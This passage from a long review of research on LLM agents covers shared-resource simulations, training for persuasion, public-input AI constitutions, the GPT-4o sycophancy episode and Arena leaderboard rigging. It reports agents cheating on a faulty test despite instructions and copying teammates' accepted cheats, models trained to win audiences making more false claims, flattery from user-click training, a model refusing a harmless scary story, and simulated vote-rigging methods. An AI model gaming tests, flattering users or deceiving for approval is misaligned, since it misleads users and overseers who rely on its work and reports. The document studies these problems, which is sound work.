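In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a renewable resource. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which the agents are fishermen who decide each month how much to catch and then discuss the results. The simulation lasts at most 12 months. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

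If five agents each catch 10 units a month, the 50 that remain double to 100, so the agents can keep fishing all year and catch 120 each. If they each try to catch 12 a month, they empty the lake in the third month and end up with only 32 each.

Few of the models in the original study kept the fishery from collapsing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models survived more often. These results suggest that better reasoning should help, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded the opposite from the public-goods game.

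Newer models can still exhaust a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents ran households that shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each run used four copies of a single model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. It contained no instruction to cooperate, and the agents could not communicate.

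Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25, so the four together were short by 11. The reserve could hold 60 and started half full. When it held *S*, it gained

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{60}\right)$$

in each round, where *r* set the speed of renewal. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and shrinks as it empties. The researchers varied *r* so that the maximum gain was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours.

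All three models preserved the reserve when its maximum gain covered the shortage of 11. When the maximum was 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The households could have prevented this by each giving up only about half a kilowatt-hour a night. Instead, the agents' requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 21 percent more than the maximum gain. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run and hit the same households that had overdrawn the reserve.

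Selfishness alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four selfish households would preserve the reserve if each valued a unit of service in the next round at 95 percent of a unit now. At 90 percent, the households would run it down about as far as the models did. The models thus behaved like impatient planners, but a poor understanding of how the reserve renewed itself or a failure to anticipate the other agents could also explain their behavior. Unlike a selfish player in the public-goods game, a selfish household that was patient enough had good reason to cooperate by saving energy.

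*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested whether five agents in the GovSim fishery did better when they could write their own rules, which the simulation enforced. When fish were abundant, writing rules raised the share of runs in which the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. It gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five agents and no limit on fishing could have saved everyone.

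### Reasoning, wording and payoffs

Five experiments or comparisons bear directly on whether reasoning makes agents less cooperative, because they changed how much the same model reasoned.

| Model and change | Result with less reasoning | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low to high effort (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | contributed 9.3 of 20 tokens | contributed 12.6 |
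| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without and with a thinking mode (Affonso) | cooperated 28.5% of the time | cooperated 26.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, low to high effort (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | reserve 46% below its most productive level on average | 10% below |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low to high effort (same experiment) | 39% below | 46% below, a difference that could be chance |
| Grok-4.3, low to high effort (same experiment) | 58% below | 58% below |

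None of these comparisons shows a clear loss of cooperation, but one of Bin Tareaf's does. When he told Qwen3-8B to reason step by step in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. Reasoning may simply help a model follow the payoffs, which would lead it to preserve a fishery but free ride in a public-goods game. Some support for this explanation comes from a modified ultimatum game in which Bin Tareaf gave agents 40 points for refusing an offer, so they should have refused any offer below 40. Of 12 models, only the one specially trained in reasoning consistently did so. But results from a single small model cannot settle the question, and the mixed results for GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 do not fit the explanation well.

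Some of the agents' behaviour has nothing to do with payoffs. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Such extreme sensitivity was unusual. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing the content of the prompt, such as by telling an agent to be self-interested, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. A model's apparent selfishness or generosity may therefore be a result of the prompt researchers gave it.

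Some studies are less exposed to this problem than others. Affonso randomised the order and names of the options. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and rewrote the game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the contrast between the two models largely remained. But models' training data also includes accounts of these famous experiments, so good behaviour in a laboratory game could partly come from memory, which an agent could not rely on when booking appointments.

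### Training models to win customers

The agents in these games had finished their training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when competition shapes the training itself. In three simulated markets, two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

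For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions of a text. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning version. In the variant in the table, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked the new texts for falsehoods.

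| Market | Model | Win rate against its untrained version | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

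False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common with both models.

The abstract makes the trade-off look steeper. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the second is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. It also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

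False claims explain little of the trained Llama's success in sales. In a thousand comparisons, it won about 59 more than an even split, but only about 3 more of its pitches per thousand contained a false claim. A seller could probably remove the false pitches and keep most of the gain. On social media, Qwen's 31 extra false posts per thousand could explain at most about two fifths of its 75 extra wins.

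Competition would still make the public worse off if sellers skipped that check. A win rate compares one seller with another, so if both trained their models this way, each would return to a 50 percent win rate and customers would read more false claims. El and Zou warn of such a race to the bottom, but they did not simulate repeated rounds of competition between rival firms.

The researchers tested whether real people share the simulated customers' tastes. People preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The test covered only sales, and participants chose the product description that made them more likely to buy. Real customers can also return a product, complain or sue, which would make deception less profitable than it was in the simulation.

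### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also make each other behave worse when they are not competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions of each one in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task honestly. Cheating meant writing code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it.

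About four fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. The figures below come from several of the experiments with this model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
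| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no mark and the same warning | 20% |

A cheat in the file gives an agent both a working method and a sign that others tolerate it. To separate these influences, Vaid kept the program the same and changed its label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when the file marked it as accepted, so apparent permission mattered. But many also copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing a method mattered too. Permission could also lead agents to cheat without any example. Among agents with an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared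 with 4 of 68 who did not read this.

The effect partly lasted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty file. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one agent's cheating does not always spread.

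In this experiment, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. This resembles the problem Gabriel and colleagues fear, that cooperation based on social norms may be easier to destroy than to restore. The agents were not in a social dilemma, because the experiment did not make cheating profitable for one agent at the others' expense.

The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied greatly by model. It raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking of developers in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The two studies used different models and tasks. Honest agents could never pass Vaid's task,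 which made it unusually harsh, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show how easily cheating spreads once it appears, but they are weak evidence of how often it would appear in ordinary work.

### Whether alignment composes

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses results like these to argue that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned. Developers train and test models one at a time. If alignment is supposed to make a model safe to release, the model must still behave well when it interacts with other aligned models. If developers need a separate test for groups, the test of individual models did not guarantee that safety. The same problem arises when the group deals with customers, governments and other groups of agents. The paper concludes that people must establish alignment again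 at each level.

The assistants that double-booked the tree inspector are an example of this failure under direct alignment. Social alignment is less prone to it, because an assistant that took everyone's waiting time into account would have booked one slot.

Even socially aligned agents can fail as a group if none of them sees the whole problem. Suppose a delivery firm asks one agent to find the cheapest route and another to set the departure times. The first picks a road past a school, and the second sends the trucks out at half past eight, when children are arriving. Either choice would be harmless without the other.

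Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of this problem in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). They compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that involved either advising businesses or building software. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical standards less well. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a task overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. The difference remained when the researchers excluded cases in which an agent refused the task, and human judges confirmed it on a sample.

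The other experiments support the argument less directly. The households that drained the energy reserve served even their own interests poorly, so each agent had already failed at its individual task. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal to be aligned with. In Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated broke an explicit rule. A more natural conclusion is that these agents were never reliably aligned and that testing them alone had hidden this. Claude Opus 5.5 kept to the rule whatever its teammates did, so a team consisting only of such agents would presumably have stayed honest.

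The paper also cites work by De Marzo and colleagues, in which pressure to conform pushed groups of agents towards the opposite of their original opinions. That study counts an agent as aligned if it keeps its default opinion, so an agent persuaded by a good argument to change its opinion would count as misaligned. The paper concedes that none of its studies started with agents known to be fully aligned.

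The experiments strongly support the claim that a model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. They provide much weaker evidence that fully aligned agents would form harmful groups. To test whether they would, researchers would first have to expose each agent to everything it might meet in the group, including teammates that cheat, and keep only the agents that behaved well throughout. If a team of those agents still caused harm, the cause would have to be how they divided the work, what each of them knew, or the incentives that connected them.

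## Trials in which the public helped decide how AI behaves

Checking whether an AI system does what a group of people wants requires knowing what they want. Since 2019, several organisations have tried to find out by asking them.

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the votes into a constitution and trained a model on it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey whose results the company compared with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) present the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided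 group can endorse. They tested it on British political questions, but a developer could also use it to draft rules for AI.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, was more local. *The Right to AI* (2025) reports that participants shaped the project's algorithm in workshops. The algorithm ran an on-demand service for transporting donated food, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). Software models of the participants' judgments vote on where each donation should go, so people don't have to vote every time a donor calls.

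| Trial | Participants | Source of the options | How the answers became one result | What the result affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | participants, after 21 examples from the organisers | a score for support across two opinion groups | the training of a research model |
| OpenAI's survey | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | researchers and AI models looked for shared disagreements with the Model Spec | some wording in the Model Spec |
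| Habermas Machine | 5,734 UK residents | a language model, using participants' opinions | a ranked vote | nothing outside the experiment |
| WeBuildAI | people involved in the food service | the organisations that could take the food | a vote by models of the participants | the design of the service's algorithm |

### From a participant's sentence to a training instruction

The American trial used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

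Software then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, by how they had voted. Each statement *s* received a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid A,s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid B,s)$$

Each of the two terms is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. Passing on the statement lowers the score as much as disagreeing with it.

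To decide how many public statements to keep, the organisers counted the distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. They found 95, so they kept the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

Three of the statements that passed concerned prejudice: that the AI should not make racist or sexist remarks, that it should not promote racism, and that it should not treat people differently because of their race or sexual preference. The organisers merged these by hand and reworded them as an instruction to choose the response that does these things least, which became one of the 75 principles in the public constitution.

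During training, a grader model compared two replies to a prompt and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices helped train a preference model, which serves as the reward model does in RLHF. Rewording the original statements to fit this process weakened them. A ban on racist remarks would exclude any racist reply, but a grader told to "choose the response that least encourages racism" has to pick one even if both are racist.

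### What the public constitution did to the model

Anthropic trained a second model that differed only in using the staff's constitution instead of the public's. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard benchmark. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but judged the staff's version slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 Elo points means that it would win about 53 percent of comparisons on harmlessness.

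Some principles had effects that their supporters may not have wanted. One principle was that the grader should prefer the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Another was to prefer responses that indicate learning and improvement. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as constantly improving. The staff's version answered, more accurately, that it did not learn from its conversations. The public constitution also contains several principles about honesty, but they did not prevent the misleading answer.

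Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. The question about the branch near a power line would produce such a conflict, because the public constitution favours the reply that is most helpful, the one that best respects human autonomy and the one least likely to cause harm, and these could be three different replies. As in the discursive dilemma, people can agree on every general rule and still disagree about a particular case. *C3AI* (2025) adds that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

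### How other rules would have changed the list

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The process was much stricter than that in one respect, because a statement could not reach a score of 0.723 unless at least 72.3 percent of each group agreed with it. The table shows scores for three invented statements, calculated using the sizes of the real groups before the organisers removed invalid participants.

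| | Group A (708 people) | Group B (386 people) | Everyone | Group-aware score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% agree | 50% agree | 79% agree | 0.48 | no |
| Statement 2 | 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | no |
| Statement 3 | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 | yes |

A simple majority vote would have accepted all three statements. Statement 2 is more popular than statement 3 but narrowly fails because its support is less even.

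But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose a tenth of the participants have a disability and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly between the two groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily.

The number of groups can also change which statement ranks higher. Suppose 90 percent of group B supports each of two statements. In group A, the first statement has the support of everyone in one half and 60 percent of the other half, while the second has 78 percent support in each half. With two groups, the first statement scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70. If the software treated the halves of group A as separate groups, the second would score higher, at 0.55 to 0.54.

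The organisers acknowledge that they had no principled reason for the 0.723 cutoff. They wanted a constitution similar in length to one that had worked before. If they had matched the 58 principles in the staff's constitution instead of its 95 ideas, the public constitution would have lost 17 of its 75 principles.

Chance also affected which statements passed. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each received about 139 votes, about 49 of them from group B, and a score near the cut-off had a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.1. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close enough to the cut-off that another sample of a thousand Americans could have changed whether they passed.

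### Who controlled the agenda

Agenda control is political scientists' term for the power to decide what people vote on. Huang and colleagues argue that their seed statements probably made little difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 75 final principles contain a seed statement, either alone or merged with participants' own versions, so the organisers wrote part of what they later described as the public's constitution. This does not prove that the seeds swayed anyone, since many people would have proposed a rule against racism anyway.

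The seed statements also included two opposing ones, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups to be included in the constitution. A rule that keeps only statements with broad support tends to leave out the questions on which people most need a decision. This helps explain why the organisers found so little polarisation in the result.

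The moderators had a larger influence, because they removed about three quarters of the submissions. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do that. An AI agent with email access now can, so the same suggestion would raise a serious question today.

When merging similar statements, the organisers also had to decide how much influence repeated ideas should have. They combined three statements, submitted independently, that asked for accessibility for people with disabilities into one principle. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers' first account of the trial, explains that keeping duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. But some participants had submitted similar ideas only because Polis had not shown them the earlier versions. The organisers were unsure whether they had made the right choice. Near-copies pose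 a similar problem in RLHF.

OpenAI kept more control over the agenda. Its staff chose the prompts, and each participant ranked four prepared answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts. Participants explained their rankings and could write their own criteria for a good answer, but they could not raise a new subject. They did, however, judge actual replies, which reveals problems that are hard to see in abstract rules. For example, someone who votes for a rule that a chatbot should be "least scary" might well choose a ghost story if shown one.

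OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time on average, and least often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50 percent. An average of 80 percent could mean that everyone accepts most of the Model Spec or that a fifth of people reject nearly all of it. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Model Spec.

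### Who took part

The American sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. But the organisers accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. This is a much stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT, which the organisers note was true of 58 percent of Americans. In pilots without this filter, people submitted confused or off-topic statements. The filter therefore improved the answers by excluding people who knew little about AI, although the resulting models may affect them too.

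OpenAI required its participants to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has around 4 percent of the world's population. The company describes its sample as diverse but small and acknowledges the selection bias.

Both organisers recruited a sample instead of waiting for volunteers. This avoids much of the problem that careful participation takes more effort than the likely benefit to the participant justifies, but it does not make people do more than they have to. The instructions in the American trial allowed participants to stop after 40 votes, and they cast about 38 on average, so most apparently did little more than the minimum. Adding a statement was optional, yet participants added more than one each on average. Either duty and interest motivated some of them, or typing a sentence was too little trouble to put them off.

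People have even less reason to answer carefully if the organiser may ignore the result. In the earlier example of a panel of 101 residents, the gain from reading the replies properly would fall from about 80 cents to 40 if the city followed the panel's advice only half the time. *The Right to AI* warns of participation fatigue when repeated consultations change nothing. Birhane and colleagues point out that abstaining can be a form of participation, so not everyone who stays away is free riding.

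### When people deliberate before they vote

Participants in the American and OpenAI trials did not discuss their answers with one another. The Habermas Machine offers limited discussion. Five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then selects which drafts to show the group, using a method that near-identical drafts cannot distort. The participants rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions for a final vote.

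Tessler and colleagues compared the system's first statements with those of human mediators in 75 groups. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, who could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the system's statement 56 percent of the time. The margin was modest, and the study did not test professional mediators.

People's own opinions also moved closer together after they used the system. Agreement within a group, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side, rose by about eight points, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Among groups that used the system, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

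Such convergence could mean that the majority pressured the minority into agreeing. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, but its views carried 36 percent of the weight in the revised statements. Even so, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32 percent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 percent.

In a later trial, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine political questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, so the idea would have narrowly passed in a vote held after the discussion but not before. Whoever schedules the vote can therefore decide the outcome, like the official who set the order of votes in the branch example. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts in opinion. But the sessions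 had no expert witnesses and the system does not check facts, so people could come to agree on a mistaken view.

People may also agree on a statement without deciding how an AI should behave. The three groups of residents might all endorse a text saying that safety matters, that adults deserve information and that opinions differ about cutting branches near power lines. The text would describe their views fairly, but it would not specify how the assistant should reply. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement. They see it as common ground for later proposals, so a group would still need a way to choose among those proposals.

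### Who had the last word

The instructions for the American trial described the statements as rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The organisers trained only a small research model on them. Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot, continued to use the constitution written by staff. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the trial, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

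OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to its survey, but only after internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported allowing political content tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and it postponed allowing erotica until it had done more research and product work.

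OpenAI defends its review by saying that participants judged one conversation at a time and could not see dangers such as mass manipulation. This is a good reason not to treat the survey as a vote, but OpenAI designed the survey and could have explained those dangers and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it says public input is less likely to change the rules with the most authority over its models.

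Critics say these trials consult the public without giving it power. A company can answer that a thousand survey respondents are not accountable to the public either, and that it will get the blame if a rule they chose hurts someone. That argument supports a veto over dangerous rules, but is much weaker for matters such as tone or political balance. A company could agree in advance to follow the public's decision on those matters and to publicly explain any veto it used elsewhere.

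As of March 2026, OpenAI used public feedback to revise its Model Spec but was not bound by it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this feedback among the regular reasons for updating the document and credits it with many changes. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping to write Claude's constitution as an Anthropic employee.

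Some campaigners therefore want to take the decision away from the companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that a few executives and officials make the important choices in private meetings, and that legitimate governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Someone would still have to invite the assembly's members and set its agenda, and companies or governments would have to accept its decisions.

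### What a single trial can establish

Anthropic trained its two models with the same data and settings but different constitutions, so the comparison is good evidence that a constitution written by the public can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about the size of each change, because the organisers report only one final model for each constitution, and two models trained on the same constitution might also differ somewhat.

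The trial cannot establish that the public constitution represents what Americans want unless the organisers repeat the process with a new sample, different seed statements and different moderators. If the second constitution closely matched the first, the choices described above would have mattered little, but if half the principles changed, it would be hard to call either version the will of the public.

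Another useful and cheaper test would have been to invite the original participants back, let them use both models without knowing which was which, and ask which one better followed the rules they had voted for. The people who rated Anthropic's models were instead hired separately from the people who wrote the rules.

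## What has been observed in deployed systems

A few thousand people suggest rules through consultations, but deployed systems also learn from the casual feedback of far more people, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button under a reply. In April 2025, this kind of feedback helped produce a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

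During training, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weights given to training signals can change which reply training favors. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 70 percent of the weight, the frank reply wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training then makes flattery more common.

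ChatGPT's sycophancy could have arisen with only one user, so it need not be a failure to combine people's preferences. Someone may enjoy praise for a business plan, click thumbs-up, and lose their savings a year later. The click records how the reply felt at the time, which is a poor measure of whether it helped, and no voting rule can correct for that. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this reading, since it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

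In the same account, OpenAI adds that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, which is a problem of aggregation. OpenAI promised to let people choose between personalities. That helps users who disagree about tone, but not those who reward flattery and later regret it. Aggregation may also have contributed in two ways that OpenAI does not discuss. People who click the buttons may differ from those who don't, and the buttons don't record the views of third parties, such as a colleague who receives an angry message that ChatGPT encouraged.

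OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But the test measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it had much the same blind spot as the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. It has since said that it will block a release over such problems even when user tests look good.

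OpenAI's account is credible about the order of events, because the company had the records and was admitting a mistake. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also added newer data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the clicks, OpenAI would have had to train an otherwise identical version without them.

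### Ranking models by popular vote

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Arena then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model. A high rank brings a developer customers and investors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

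Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that one Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

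Picking the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in a ranking, and they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as the paper discloses.

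Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any developer may test private versions, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It also objected that the paper's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. The paper's figures for those gains are also inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

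Even 11 points can matter in a close ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the twentieth in only 58 percent of comparisons. On Arena's scale that is a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so 11 points would be worth nearly four places until the new votes came in. A launch gets most of its publicity during that period.

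Willison points out that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores. This incentive creates a collective-action problem. Ranks are relative, so if every developer tested 27 versions, the gains from luck would largely cancel out, and volunteers would be voting on models that nobody intends to release. The problem is milder to the extent that testing improves the models developers do release, because users then benefit from those votes.

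### Private versions, copies and rigged votes

Private versions only partly resemble the near-copies that distort RLHF. Near-copies change reward scores because annotators disagree, and collecting more answers does not remove the effect. Hays and colleagues show that an extra copy of a model can help its developer even when all voters have the same tastes, because votes are noisy and each copy has another chance to rank higher by luck. That advantage disappears with unlimited votes. Their analysis covers copies that stay in the public ranking, whereas a private version leaves after its test.

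One proposal is for each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes put those models in a different order, the models that are out of order all receive the lowest score among them, so a developer gains nothing from a copy that scores well by luck.

The closer parallel is a developer who enters copies of someone else's model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this and other tricks on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

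| What the manipulator does | Largest rise in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Casts up to 10,000 votes, each for whichever model's win helps the target most | 20 places |
| Adds up to 10,000 prompts in a language in which the target does well, with honest votes | 15 places |
| Enters ten copies of a model that usually beats the target's rivals but loses to the target | 15 places |
| Combines the copies with the prompts | 45 places |

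The second trick needs no false votes. In the simulation, adding prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. Whoever chooses the prompts can therefore change the ranking almost as much as someone who casts false votes. The copies usually moved a model by only one to seven places.

A dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote which reply. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple statistics on word use could do this with more than 95 percent accuracy. In its simulation, lifting a model from fifth place to first took about 3,100 votes, but the target appeared so rarely that the manipulator had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reduced the effort by also voting on pairs that did not include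 the target, so that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. The annotator who pretended to prefer the plain answer to the one with a warning benefited from the same kind of lie.

All these attacks were simulated, and Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no real attempts. It limits votes per IP address and screens out automated traffic. Its main text ranking also has more than five million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the effort needed to rig a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Rigging is feasible and profitable enough to be a concern, but nobody has shown that it has changed a published rank.

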